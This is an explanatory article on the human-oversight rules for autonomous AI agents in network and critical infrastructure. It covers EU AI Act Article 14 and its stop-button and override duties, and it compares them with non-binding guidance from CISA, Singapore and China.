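Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output, bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on what it produces.

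For critical infrastructure, these duties apply from December 2, 2027. The EU had originally set the date for August 2026 but postponed it.

It is unclear how many network agents the duties will cover. In critical digital infrastructure, only AI that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk. The Act's examples include fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres, so an agent that edits routing policy to relieve congestion might not qualify. If it does, the "safe state" requirement could be hard to meet, because stopping an agent doesn't undo its changes. Under Article 14, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The article doesn't prohibit full autonomy or specify how long a clean record should be.

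Other governments have mostly issued guidance. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water plants. They advise operators to consider whether AI suits the task, test it before use, keep people involved in important decisions, and make sure the equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles aren't binding and were written for industrial plants rather than telecom networks. But a phone network depends on the power grid, so its operator has an interest in whether the power company follows them.

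Under Singapore's guidance on AI agents, organisations should define the points at which a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one. A Chinese framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. An operator could follow both documents and still move an AI to the next stage after 3,000 clean changes.
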